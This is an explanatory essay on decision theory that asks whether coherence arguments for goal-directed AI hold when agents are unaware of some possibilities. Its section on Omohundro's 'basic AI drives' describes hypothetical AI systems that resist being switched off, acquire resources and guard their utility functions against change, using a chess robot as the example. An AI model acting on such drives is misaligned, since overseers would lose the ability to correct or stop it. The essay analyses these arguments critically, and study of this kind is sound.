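# Do coherence arguments for goal-directed AI hold when agents are unaware of some possibilities?

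## The coherence argument and the decision theory behind it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. An agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Under the orthodox version, expected utility theory, the agent scores every possible outcome, weights each score by the outcome's probability under each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent whose preferences do not fit this pattern can lose things it values and get nothing in return.

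Since 2007, some writers on AI safety have used these arguments to predict that very capable AI systems will pursue goals, gather resources and resist interference. They reason that these systems will avoid such losses and so behave like consistent maximisers, which do all three. The mathematics behind the prediction describes an agent with a full list of what might happen and what it might do. No real agent has such a list, and it is not obvious how much of the prediction holds without one.

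### Preferences, lotteries and utility

Decision theorists start from an agent's comparisons between options. They write A ≽ B when the agent ranks A at least as high as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between A and B.

A ranking of options doesn't show how strongly an agent prefers one to another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. The ranking is the same whether the traveller thinks Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or hardly better than Amsterdam. Lotteries, which are options that yield each of their possible outcomes with a known probability, can be used to measure the difference. Suppose a ticket leads to Cardiff with probability p and otherwise to Amsterdam, and p is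 raised until the traveller is indifferent between the ticket and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens at p = 3/4, then on a scale where Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff scores 1, Bangkok scores 3/4, which is also the average score of the ticket (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1).

These scores are utilities, and the average is the ticket's expected utility. In general, for a lottery L that yields outcome o with probability p(o),

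EU(L) = Σ p(o) × u(o),

where the sum runs over every possible outcome. The scale has no natural zero or unit. Scores of 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff would do just as well, and would put Bangkok at 4. But the scores do constrain later choices. If someone offers the traveller an 80 per cent chance of Cardiff (and otherwise Amsterdam) in place of Bangkok, the traveller should accept, since 0.8 beats 0.75. At 70 per cent the traveller should refuse.

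An expected utility maximiser is an agent whose choices an observer can describe as picking the option with the highest probability-weighted average of fixed outcome scores. The agent doesn't have to calculate these averages itself. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) separates the claim that an AI system will actually calculate expected utilities from the weaker claim that it will act as if it did, and points out that the weaker claim is enough to predict its behaviour.

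### The axioms and the theorems

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that the pattern follows from four conditions on preferences between lotteries. Below, pA + (1−p)C stands for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, and p and q lie strictly between 0 and 1.

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent prefers one of the two or is exactly indifferent between them. (Whether advanced AI must meet this condition is in dispute.)
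- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for every C and every p. Mixing the same third prospect into both options, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are p and q such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. A good enough chance of A makes the risk of C worth running, and a bad enough chance does not.

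Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B). The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. A theorem that derives a numerical description of preferences from axioms about them is called a representation theorem.

A case that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953 illustrates what it means to lack such a description. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, people choose between two lotteries with a hundred numbered tickets. One pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34, and 2,400 dollars on the rest. The other pays 2,400 dollars whatever the ticket. Many people take the sure 2,400 dollars. But if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing in both lotteries, many of the same people switch to the lottery with the 2,500-dollar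 prize. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires that 0.34 × u(2,400) be greater than 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.01 × u(0), and the second requires that it be smaller. These people violate independence, and decision theorists still disagree about whether they are making a mistake.

So the theorem does not show that any actual agent satisfies the axioms, or that an agent who does satisfy them represents a utility function internally. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, makes a similar point about a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Suppose the administrator funds everything that costs less than 500,000 dollars per life, rejects everything above 600,000, and never meets a case in between. An observer can describe these decisions with a price of 510,000 dollars per life or with one of 590,000,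 and the administrator may never have thought of a price at all. The theorem also does not specify what an agent should value, so an agent may prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam or Amsterdam to Cardiff.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have given probabilities, which most decisions lack. A mountaineer choosing whether to try for the summit may have weather records for the region, but has to judge how far they apply to that day. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage dealt with this by deriving both probabilities and utilities from preferences.

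Savage's ingredients are states (the features of the world the agent is uncertain about and cannot control), outcomes (what the agent cares about), and acts. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for instance, assigns "miserable wet stroll" to rain and "very comfortable stroll" to no rain. Beliefs then show up in choices between bets. If someone would rather have a prize that depends on rain than the same prize depending on dry weather, it is natural to infer that they think rain more likely. Savage gave six axioms, completeness and transitivity among them, under which all such comparisons fit together into a single probability function P. The agent's preferences between acts then follow

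U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s.

To derive this much from preferences, Savage needed the agent to rank every possible act, meaning every function from states to outcomes. That includes acts nobody could perform, such as one that leads to a miserable wet stroll in dry weather. With three outcomes, there are nine acts if there are two states and 59,049 if there are ten.

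### Losing by one's own lights

Losses do not appear in either theorem. They come into the case through a different kind of argument, about what can happen to an agent who breaks an axiom.

A dominated strategy is one whose result the agent ranks below the result of another strategy available to it. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Yudkowsky illustrates both with pizza. Someone prefers mushroom to onion, onion to pineapple, and pineapple to mushroom. They start with a slice of mushroom pizza and pay a penny to swap it for pineapple. Then they swap pineapple for onion, and onion for mushroom, both for free. They end up with the slice they started with and one penny less, so they would have done better to refuse every trade.

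The example as it stands is too easy to escape. Gustafsson (2022), who defends the axioms as requirements of rationality in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that a person who foresees all the offers can reason backwards from the last one. If they held onion at that point, they would swap it for mushroom. Accepting onion therefore means ending up with mushroom, which they like less than pineapple. So they stop at pineapple, having paid a penny for a slice they preferred.

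Gustafsson repairs the argument by charging the agent at the start. The agent holds a mushroom slice and knows that it will get up to three offers, and that accepting any of them ends the trading. The first offer is to keep the mushroom slice for a penny, the second is to swap it for onion for free, and the third is to swap it for pineapple for free. The agent again works backwards. At the third offer, it would take pineapple over mushroom. The second offer is therefore a choice between onion now and pineapple later, and it would take onion. That makes the first offer a choice between mushroom minus a penny and onion. The agent prefers mushroom to onion, so it pays if a penny is too little to reverse that preference. It has then paid for a slice it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

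This version is much harder to dismiss, because the agent foresaw everything and reasoned without error. The cycle in its preferences led to the loss. The derivation assumes that the agent's preferences stay fixed throughout and that only the options still ahead of it bear on its choice at each point. Gustafsson also insists that the agent must know the whole set-up in advance, arguing that losing to somebody who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality.

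A Dutch book is the corresponding trap for beliefs. It is a set of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of an agent that believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its negation also to degree 0.51. The agent will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the statement is true, and 51 cents for one that returns a dollar if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the agent spends $1.02 and gets back $1.

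The cyclic pump supports only part of the transitivity axiom, and a coherence argument needs something similar for the other axioms. Gustafsson offers money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. Bales gives the example of an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but will never give up B for a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. This agent will pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of C from an otherwise certain A, and the same penny to remove a risk of 1 per cent, 0.01 per cent or any smaller amount. It gets something for its penny each time, so it has no guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish.

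### From theorems to AI

The argument about AI combines this material with a claim about what capable machines will be like. It has four steps.

1. An agent that is not representable as an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will be representable as an expected utility maximiser.
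4. So it will be goal-directed, meaning that it will reliably steer the world towards certain outcomes across many circumstances, and it will tend to seek resources and protect its goals.

Steve Omohundro, whose company was working on self-improving software, gave an early version of the coherence argument at a conference in September 2007. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he said it is hard to argue that an AI which came about in some complicated way will obey a particular set of axioms, and that it is a stronger argument to show that disobeying them wastes resources. He meant space, time, matter and free energy, which help with almost any goal, and he used the word "vulnerability" for anything that uses them up without benefit to the agent. An agent can waste resources even if nobody exploits it. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to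 San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley can waste petrol driving in circles between them.

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008, made the argument well known. It predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include improving themselves, protecting themselves, acquiring resources, and protecting their utility functions from change. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro used the example of a chess-playing robot. A robot that maximises wins has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then win no more games. It also has a reason to acquire more computing hardware, which would help it win, and to protect its utility function, because if that changed to favour something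 else, its future self would stop pursuing chess.

This is why the argument mattered to people worried about AI risk. It doesn't depend on malice or a badly chosen goal, since playing chess is a harmless goal. It also seemed to apply whatever the system was made of, so people could use it to reason about machines that nobody had yet built. Yudkowsky's essay took up the same reasoning ten years later, presenting the pizza example as one instance of "a large family of coherence theorems", all leading towards expected utility.

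Step 1 goes beyond what the representation theorems prove. The theorems connect the axioms to a numerical description of preferences. Showing that an agent loses something by breaking an axiom requires a money pump for each axiom. Because there is no true money pump for continuity, Bales judges this part of the argument unsupported as it stands, though a weaker standard of exploitation may repair it.

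Step 2 is a forecast. The simple case for it, given by Bales, is that developers will work hard to make AI competent, and being open to exploitation makes an AI less competent. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, adds that competition may select for agents that look like maximisers even if nobody designed them that way. Omohundro went further and expected a self-improving system to find and fix its own inconsistencies, but the theorems do not establish that. An early critique, *AI prediction case study 5*, objects that the von Neumann–Morgenstern result does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an inconsistent system will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make fixing it worthwhile, cares about that loss, and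 can change its own preferences. The pressure towards coherence might exist but be too weak to matter much. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but replies that humans may be unable to spot the remaining lapses of a much more capable machine.

A standing objection to step 4 is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so step 3 alone predicts very little.

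### What the agent has to be able to list

All of this assumes that the agent's decision problem is already specified. The expected utility of a lottery is a sum over outcomes, and that of a Savage act is a sum over states, so both sets must be specified before the calculation. Gustafsson also requires a final outcome to describe everything about the world that the agent cares about. Levine, applying the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to AI, suggests that the outcomes might be complete trajectories of world states, observations and actions. The options must be specified too. Completeness is a condition on every pair of lotteries or acts, and in Omohundro's description of rational choice the agent must "identify the possible actions" before it considers their consequences.

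Levine does name a serious drawback of the classical picture, its assumption of unlimited computing power, but that is a different problem from unawareness. An agent with a complete list of trajectories may lack the time to add up their utilities. Faster hardware helps with that, but it does not by itself supply missing trajectories, and an agent's list can be incomplete even when it has all the time it needs.

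Money pumps also require a list of future offers. The pizza eater who paid a penny to keep a slice could work backwards only because they knew all three offers from the start. Suppose instead that an agent makes two sensible trades, then accepts a third offer of a kind it had never conceived of, and ends up worse off than if it had made no trades. By Gustafsson's own condition, this loss need not count against the agent's preferences. Step 1 therefore rests on cases in which nothing unforeseen happens, but step 2 is a forecast about machines that will often face unforeseen events.

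Omohundro's reason for believing step 2 depends even more on foresight. In the 2007 talk, Omohundro described a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this weakness, because there were no shiny bumpers in the species' past. Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would be different because they "will proactively consider all possibilities" and repair any vulnerabilities they find. But a system searching for its own weaknesses can examine only the situations it can describe, so it will miss any weakness that involves something outside its concepts, as bumpers were outside the bird's.

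## Small worlds, large worlds and unawareness

Savage knew that nobody could list all the states his theory requires, and he discussed this difficulty in the book where he introduced the theory.

In his omelette example, Savage handles an incomplete description of a decision by adding detail to it. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must break a sixth into the same bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The states are "good" and "rotten". If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the other five, Savage doubles the number of states, so that each specifies both the condition of the egg and whether a rotten one would spoil the rest. If a ruined omelette would lead to a further decision about breakfast, Savage includes that decision in the acts, so that one of them becomes "break into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong".

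Savage summed up this approach in the proverb "look before you leap". Taken to its limit, it requires a person to choose a single detailed plan for the rest of their life, covering every contingency. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous", since nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. The opposite proverb is "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Savage's compromise was that people deal with one decision at a time, confining their attention to a world small enough that they can look before they leap.

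Savage called the full description the grand world. A small world is a simplification of it, in which each state lumps together many grand-world states. Outcomes are simplified too. Savage imagines a man named Jones choosing between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars. The convertible is a definite outcome in the small world but a gamble in the grand world, because how much Jones enjoys the car will depend on whether he gets to take a hoped-for holiday in a warm place. Savage could give no general rule for choosing a good small world and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience.

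### When a small world gives the wrong probabilities

Savage worried that the probabilities derived from an agent's bets in a small world might differ from those of the grand world, and he constructed a mathematical example in which they do. Jones's convertible is a simpler example with the same structure.

Suppose Jones thinks a dry summer and a wet summer equally likely. The convertible is worth 9 to Jones in a dry summer and 3 in a wet one, and winning nothing is worth 0. In the small world, the only outcomes are "convertible" and "nothing". One lottery ticket wins the car if the summer is dry, and is worth 1/2 × 9 = 4.5 to Jones. A second wins the car if the summer is wet, and is worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. Savage's method treats the car as equally valuable in both cases, so it attributes the whole difference in the tickets' value to belief. The first ticket is worth three times as much as the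 second, so the method gives a dry summer a probability of 3/4 instead of Jones's actual 1/2.

In general, if P is the grand-world probability, and g and h are the worse and better prizes, the small-world probability of an event B is

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where E(h − g) is the average difference in value between the prizes and E(h − g | B) is the average difference if B occurs. For Jones, Q(dry) = 1/2 × 9/6 = 3/4.

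Jones's small-world preferences do not reveal the error. They can satisfy all of Savage's axioms if the small world also contains a finely graded chance device, such as a spinner that has no bearing on the car's value. The figure of 3/4 does no harm as long as the car is the only prize, because the car's average value is 6 and 3/4 × 6 gives the correct 4.5 for the first ticket. But it can lead Jones to choose the worse bet when the prizes have values that do not depend on the weather. Suppose Jones can have either a prize worth 6 if the summer is wet or a prize worth 3 if it is dry. With a probability of 3/4 for a dry summer, the wet bet has an expected value of 1.5 and the dry bet 2.25, so Jones takes the dry bet. With the grand-world probability of 1/2, the wet bet has an expected value of 3 and the dry bet 1.5.

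Savage found the condition that rules this out, which is that the average difference in value between the prizes is the same whichever small-world event occurs. Draws from a drum of numbered tickets normally meet it, because the number drawn has no other effect on the person's life. But checking the condition in general means examining the grand world, which small worlds are supposed to make unnecessary. Savage thought the danger of being misled was remote, but called the lack of a usable test "ground for caution".

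Jones breaks no axiom in the small world, and a money pump only works against an agent that breaks one. A search for exploitable preferences within that world would therefore find nothing to correct. An AI system could pass the same search and still make choices that it would reject if it had a fuller description of its situation.

Later writers drew different lessons. Joyce (1999), in *Decision Problems*, keeps Savage's acts, states and outcomes apart but treats all three as propositions. This makes the simplification easier to see, since "Jones owns a convertible" is true in many situations that Jones would value differently. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) reports that Joyce also argued that David Lewis's causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about, fails to apply to the small-world decisions people actually face. The difficulty therefore extends beyond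 Savage's system. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, goes furthest, arguing that people construct small worlds and that an expected utility calculation is an argument by analogy, which compares a real decision to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. Where the analogy is poor, other arguments may be better.

### Ways of not knowing

Jones could have described the missing detail, since everyone knows that summers vary. An agent in a large world cannot list all the relevant states, outcomes and options. This differs from several more familiar kinds of ignorance, and an example helps to distinguish them.

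In the 1920s Australians released a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson base an example on this in *Beyond Uncertainty*. A conservationist can release the moth or keep uprooting the cactus by hand, and considers two states, one in which the moth will eat the cactus and one in which it won't. The cases in the table differ in what the conservationist knows.

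| Kind of ignorance | The conservationist's position |
|---|---|
| Risk | Knows that nine in ten such releases succeed, but not whether this one will |
| Unknown probabilities | Has no record of earlier releases from which to estimate the chance of success |
| Mis-specified model | Calculates as if the moth had no predators, when ants in fact eat its larvae |
| Failure to work out consequences | Has figures which imply that the moth will die out in winter, but has not done the sums |
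| Unawareness | Has never considered that the moth might eat native plants |
| Awareness of unawareness | Expects that the moth might do some harm that nobody has thought of |

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, place risk and unknown probabilities in small worlds, because more information could supply the missing probabilities. They use "uncertainty" only for large worlds, where the states and outcomes themselves are unknown.

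A mis-specified model need not involve unawareness. The conservationist may know about the ants and leave them out to keep the calculation short. Failing to work out a consequence is also different from unawareness. The conservationist already lists "the moth fails" as a possibility, and finishing the calculation would only change its probability. Standard models of knowledge exclude such failures because they assume that an agent knows every logical truth and everything that follows from what it knows. Unawareness also violates that assumption. Halpern and Piermont (2018) point out in *Partial Awareness* that someone who lacks the notion of a quantum computer can't even know that quantum computers either are or are not faster than conventional ones.

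Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if the agent could factor it into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. Under this deliberately broad definition, early industrialists were unaware of the greenhouse effect, which was beyond the science of their time, and a job-seeker who forgets to think about health is unaware of that consideration. An AI system could likewise have a fact in its memory and still be unaware of it, if it couldn't use that fact in the decision at hand.

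Unawareness also differs from assigning a possibility zero probability. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, suggest telling the two apart by informing the agent that some event might or might not happen. This is no evidence either way, so an agent who had considered the event and ruled it out has no reason to change its decision. But a conservationist who hears for the first time that the moth might or might not eat native plants may well call off the release.

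An agent that knows it is unaware of something can take some precautions. Halpern and Piermont imagine a buyer who has read a magazine article about quantum computers. The buyer knows that some property distinguishes them from ordinary computers, but not what it is. The buyer can still think about what such a machine would be worth. But if there are two kinds of machine and the buyer wants only one, the buyer cannot write a contract that guarantees that kind, because the buyer cannot state the difference. A buyer who knew the difference but was uncertain which kind was on sale could make the contract conditional on the kind.

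### Refinement and expansion

Suppose the conservationist now learns that the moth might eat native plants. Awareness has grown, and it can grow in two ways.

Refinement splits possibilities already on the list. If "the moth eats the cactus" left open whether the moth also eats other plants, it can be split into "eats the cactus only" and "eats the cactus and native plants". "The moth does not eat the cactus" splits in the same way, so the conservationist has four states instead of two. Expansion adds a possibility that was not on the list. If the conservationist had assumed that the moth would harm nothing else, both old states included that assumption, and neither covered a world in which the moth becomes a pest.

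As Steele and Stefánsson note, the same discovery can count as either refinement or expansion, depending on what the agent had implicitly assumed. The difference affects what the old probabilities meant. After a refinement, a probability of 0.9 for "eats the cactus" still refers to the same event, and the agent only has to divide it. After an expansion, the agent learns that its old probabilities added up to 1 over an incomplete list of possibilities. The section "Beliefs that change when awareness grows" discusses how those probabilities should change.

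Refinement can still overturn a decision. The conservationist scored "cactus eradicated" as one good outcome, but it now covers both a success and an ecological disaster. Options can be missing as well as states. A modern conservationist would also consider a targeted chemical or a different insect.

### Why a fixed set of states leaves no room for unawareness

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved that the standard framework cannot represent unawareness by keeping one complete set of states and letting the agent know less about it.

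An earlier example by the economist John Geanakoplos shows both the appeal of the idea and the problem with it. A scientist runs a routine experiment. If the ozone layer is disintegrating, the result will surprise the scientist, who will then discover the cause. Otherwise, the result will be as expected and the scientist will never think of ozone. The model has one state for each case. In the first state, the scientist considers only that state possible. In the second, the scientist considers both possible, because nothing has ruled out the first. The scientist is then considering a possibility that was supposed never to have come to mind.

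The general result uses a set Ω of states, with events as subsets of Ω. K(E) is the event that the agent knows E, U(E) is the event that the agent is unaware of E, and ¬ stands for "not". Dekel and colleagues impose three conditions on unawareness:

1. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.
2. U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). An agent who is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that it doesn't know E.
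3. K(U(E)) = ∅. An agent never knows that it is unaware of E in particular, though it may know that it is unaware of something.

Suppose the agent is unaware of E. By condition 1, it is also unaware of U(E). Condition 2, applied to U(E), then implies that the agent doesn't know that it doesn't know U(E). But by condition 3, "the agent doesn't know U(E)" is true in every state, so it is the event Ω. The agent therefore doesn't know Ω, that is, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω).

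Standard models rule this out. They usually have the property of necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, which means that the agent always knows what is true in every state. Given necessitation, U(E) is empty for every E, so nobody is ever unaware of anything. They usually also have the property of monotonicity, which means that if E is a subset of F, an agent who knows E also knows F. Every event is a subset of Ω, so given monotonicity, an agent that doesn't know Ω knows nothing. Even without necessitation, then, only an agent that knows nothing can be unaware of something.

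Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using the same states as both the modeller's and the agent's descriptions of the world. If the agent is unaware of something, its descriptions must be less complete than the modeller's. Later models separate the two sets of descriptions. Halpern and Piermont, for instance, give each state its own language and specify which parts of that language each agent is aware of. An agent can then fail to know a logical truth because the statement contains a word the agent is unaware of.

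The theorem is about knowledge, not preference, so it does not refute expected utility theory. But it rules out a simple defence of the coherence argument that treats an unaware agent as an ordinary Savage agent with poor information about a complete set of states.

### The catch-all

Another defence is to complete the list with one more entry, "something I have not thought of". This catch-all makes the probabilities add up to 1 again, and it suits an agent that is aware of its unawareness. The agent then has to give the entry a probability and a utility.

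A probability is easier to supply than a utility. A conservationist could count how often past releases produced surprises and use that rate, although the record may be a poor guide to a new kind of release. To supply a utility, the agent has to score outcomes that it can't describe.

In an example from Dekel and colleagues, a person can buy an umbrella, save the money or invest it in Haiti, and thinks only about whether it will rain. The umbrella is worth 5 if it rains and 6 if not, and saving is worth 0 if it rains and 8 if not. The investment is worth 10, unless there is a revolution in Haiti, which the person hasn't thought of, when it is worth −100. Unlike the other two options, the investment has no definite value in either state the person recognises.

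Suppose rain has a probability of 1/2, so that the umbrella is worth 5.5 on average and saving is worth 4. The investor also gives "something unforeseen" a probability of 1 per cent and assumes that it would affect only the investment. The decision then depends on how the investor scores the unforeseen outcome, and the investor has no information about what that score should be. If the score is −100, the investment is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 and is the best option. If the score is −1,000, the investment is worth −0.1 and is the worst.

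Economists have tried several ways around this. In one proposal that Dekel and colleagues describe, the investor assumes by default that there will be no revolution. In some settings that is equivalent to giving a revolution zero probability, which models of unawareness were supposed to improve on. In another proposal, by Paolo Ghirardato, an act can lead to a set of outcomes in a single state, here −100 and 10. That helps an investor who knows how badly things could go without knowing why, but not one who doesn't know the range of possible outcomes.

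Peter Fishburn proposed a more radical idea, defining a state as an assignment of an outcome to every option. With three options and numerical payoffs, each state is a list of three numbers. These states cover every surprise, since any surprise must show up as some payoff. But Savage's theorem would then require the agent to rank every function from states to payoffs, most of which nobody could ever be offered. Dekel and colleagues object that this makes the theory untestable even in principle. The construction also takes the options and possible payoffs as given, so it doesn't help an agent that has overlooked an option.

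The agent has to choose something, but its choice reveals very little about the value it assigns to the catch-all. An investor who buys the umbrella may be acting on a 1 per cent chance of something worse than −440, or on a 10 per cent chance of something worse than −35. Either description fits the purchase, much as many prices per life could fit the choices of Yudkowsky's hospital administrator.

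### Would advanced AI face large worlds?

There are three main reasons to doubt that a much more capable machine would escape the difficulties people have, even if it didn't share their small memories and short lives.

The first is size. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is bigger than the agent, so an agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed way of behaving and should keep adapting instead. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger!* that the world remains bigger however large the agent becomes. They treat an agent as a program running inside its environment, which could be Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The Game of Life can simulate any computer, so an agent could exist in it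 as a pattern covering a finite part of the grid. Enlarging the pattern would still leave infinitely many cells outside it. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent faces a partly hidden environment with infinitely many states.

This establishes a limit on detail, which is not quite the same as unawareness, since even a very small agent can cover an infinite world with two states, "rain" and "no rain". But the agent's size does mean that it must use small worlds, so it faces Savage's problem of choosing them well. It will be unaware of something relevant whenever it leaves out a distinction that matters and cannot restore it when deciding.

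Other agents make the list harder to complete. To list everything a rival system might do, an AI would have to include plans that the rival has not yet invented. If the rival is as complex as the AI itself, a complete working model of it could take up all the AI's capacity, leaving none for the rest of the world. The rival's plans may also depend on what it expects the AI to do.

Agents can also be unaware of possibilities that have yet to be discovered. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the alternative was imported coal. According to Steele and Stefánsson, the decision-makers took no account of climate change, and they were presumably also unaware of some of today's ways of generating power from wind and sun. They were therefore missing a relevant reason as well as some options. More intelligence would not have let them list every future discovery in advance, because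 they would have had to make a discovery to write down its content. A more capable system may make discoveries faster, in which case its list of possibilities will also go out of date faster.

The best reply to all three points comes from the theory of universal artificial intelligence. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, does not begin with a hand-made list of states. Its hypotheses are programs, each of which takes in the agent's actions and returns probabilities for what the agent will observe next. AIXI's beliefs are a weighted mixture of all of them,

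ξ = Σ 2^(−ℓ(ν)) × ν,

where ν ranges over the hypotheses and ℓ(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. A hypothesis that takes 10 bits to write down has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Every computable hypothesis has some weight from the start. If a computer could simulate a world in which the moth attacks native plants, AIXI has already allowed for what it would observe in that world. Nothing computable lies outside the list, so AIXI would never need to expand it. Learning would consist only of shifting weight from some hypotheses to others.

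If this reply works, unawareness is a shortcoming of particular agents and not a limit on reasoning in general. But AIXI is not computable, so a real machine can only approximate it and will have examined only some of the programs when it has to act. By Steele and Stefánsson's definition, the machine is currently unaware of any possibility it could reach only by computing for longer. The restriction to computable hypotheses also excludes some worlds. AIXI's own behaviour isn't computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI will in general be missing from the first one's list. The problem of equally complex rivals therefore returns even for an ideal agent.

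Some hypotheses on AIXI's list are themselves incomplete. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine programs that stop making predictions. After some sequence of observations, a program might give one next observation a probability of 0.5 and another 0.3, then run forever without assigning the remaining 0.2. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so AIXI has to include them. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this, and find it as natural to interpret it as complete ignorance about what comes next. On this second view, the agent's beliefs are a set of probability distributions, one for each way of sharing out the missing 0.2. The agent could then judge each plan by the distribution in the set that is worst for that plan.

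In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the two interpretations lead to opposite choices. An agent presses one of two buttons at every step. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 2, but at each press there is a probability of 1/2 that the predictions stop before the reward. Later rewards count for less: the first has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Always pressing the first button is worth 1. If the end of the predictions means death, with no further rewards, always pressing the second is worth 2/3, so the first button is better. If it means only ignorance, and every possible reward is at least 1, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Always pressing the second button is then worth 4/3, so the second button is better.

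This is the catch-all problem again. AIXI considers every possible sequence of observations, so it isn't unaware of any of them, but it still needs a value for the missing probability, the part of its beliefs that describes nothing. Wyeth and Hutter prove that AIXI can work with a much wider range of utility functions than the usual sum of rewards, and that the worst-case rule can make the values easier to approximate. They do not claim to have justified the rule. They note that ignorance alone is no reason for pessimism, and they leave open whether there is a better way to redistribute the missing probability.

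So any AI that someone could build will face large worlds, though many of its decisions may be no worse for it. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a commuter choosing a route to work. Nobody thinks of all the roadworks, ambulances and petrol stops that could matter, but a commuter with a good estimate of how long each route takes doesn't need to. Nor does an AI with plenty of experience of a stable task need to think of everything that could affect it. Dekel and colleagues contrast the commuter's choice with the choice between a short contract and a long one, where the main attraction of the short contract is that the parties can foresee more of what might happen before it expires. The coherence argument predicts that an AI will gather resources and guard its utility function against change. These behaviours are useful mainly over long periods, over which an AI's position is closer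 to that of someone signing a long contract.

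## The money pump against incomplete preferences

According to step 1 of the coherence argument, an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as an expected utility maximiser. This step is easiest to defend when the agent knows every offer it will receive. Even then, it is hard to justify completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Decision theorists have doubted completeness from the beginning. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Savage among those who argued against it as a requirement of rationality, although his own theorem assumes it.

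### Unranked options

A common defence of completeness is that people always choose something in the end. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argues that this defence overlooks a distinction between two ways of lacking a preference. Someone might have no preference between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, but if a dollar is added to the first pot, they will take that one. They might also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still have none if a dollar is added to the egg.

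The person is indifferent between the pots but has left the egg and the album unranked. A and B are unranked if neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds, whereas indifference requires both. The person might toss a coin in either case, so one choice can't distinguish indifference from an unranked pair, but the small improvement can. An agent that is indifferent between A and B prefers a slightly improved A to B, whereas an agent that has left them unranked may leave the improved A and B unranked too.

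No utility function fits that second pattern. If a missing preference counted as a tie, the album would score the same as the egg, and also the same as the egg plus a dollar. The egg would then score the same with or without the dollar, but the person prefers to have the dollar.

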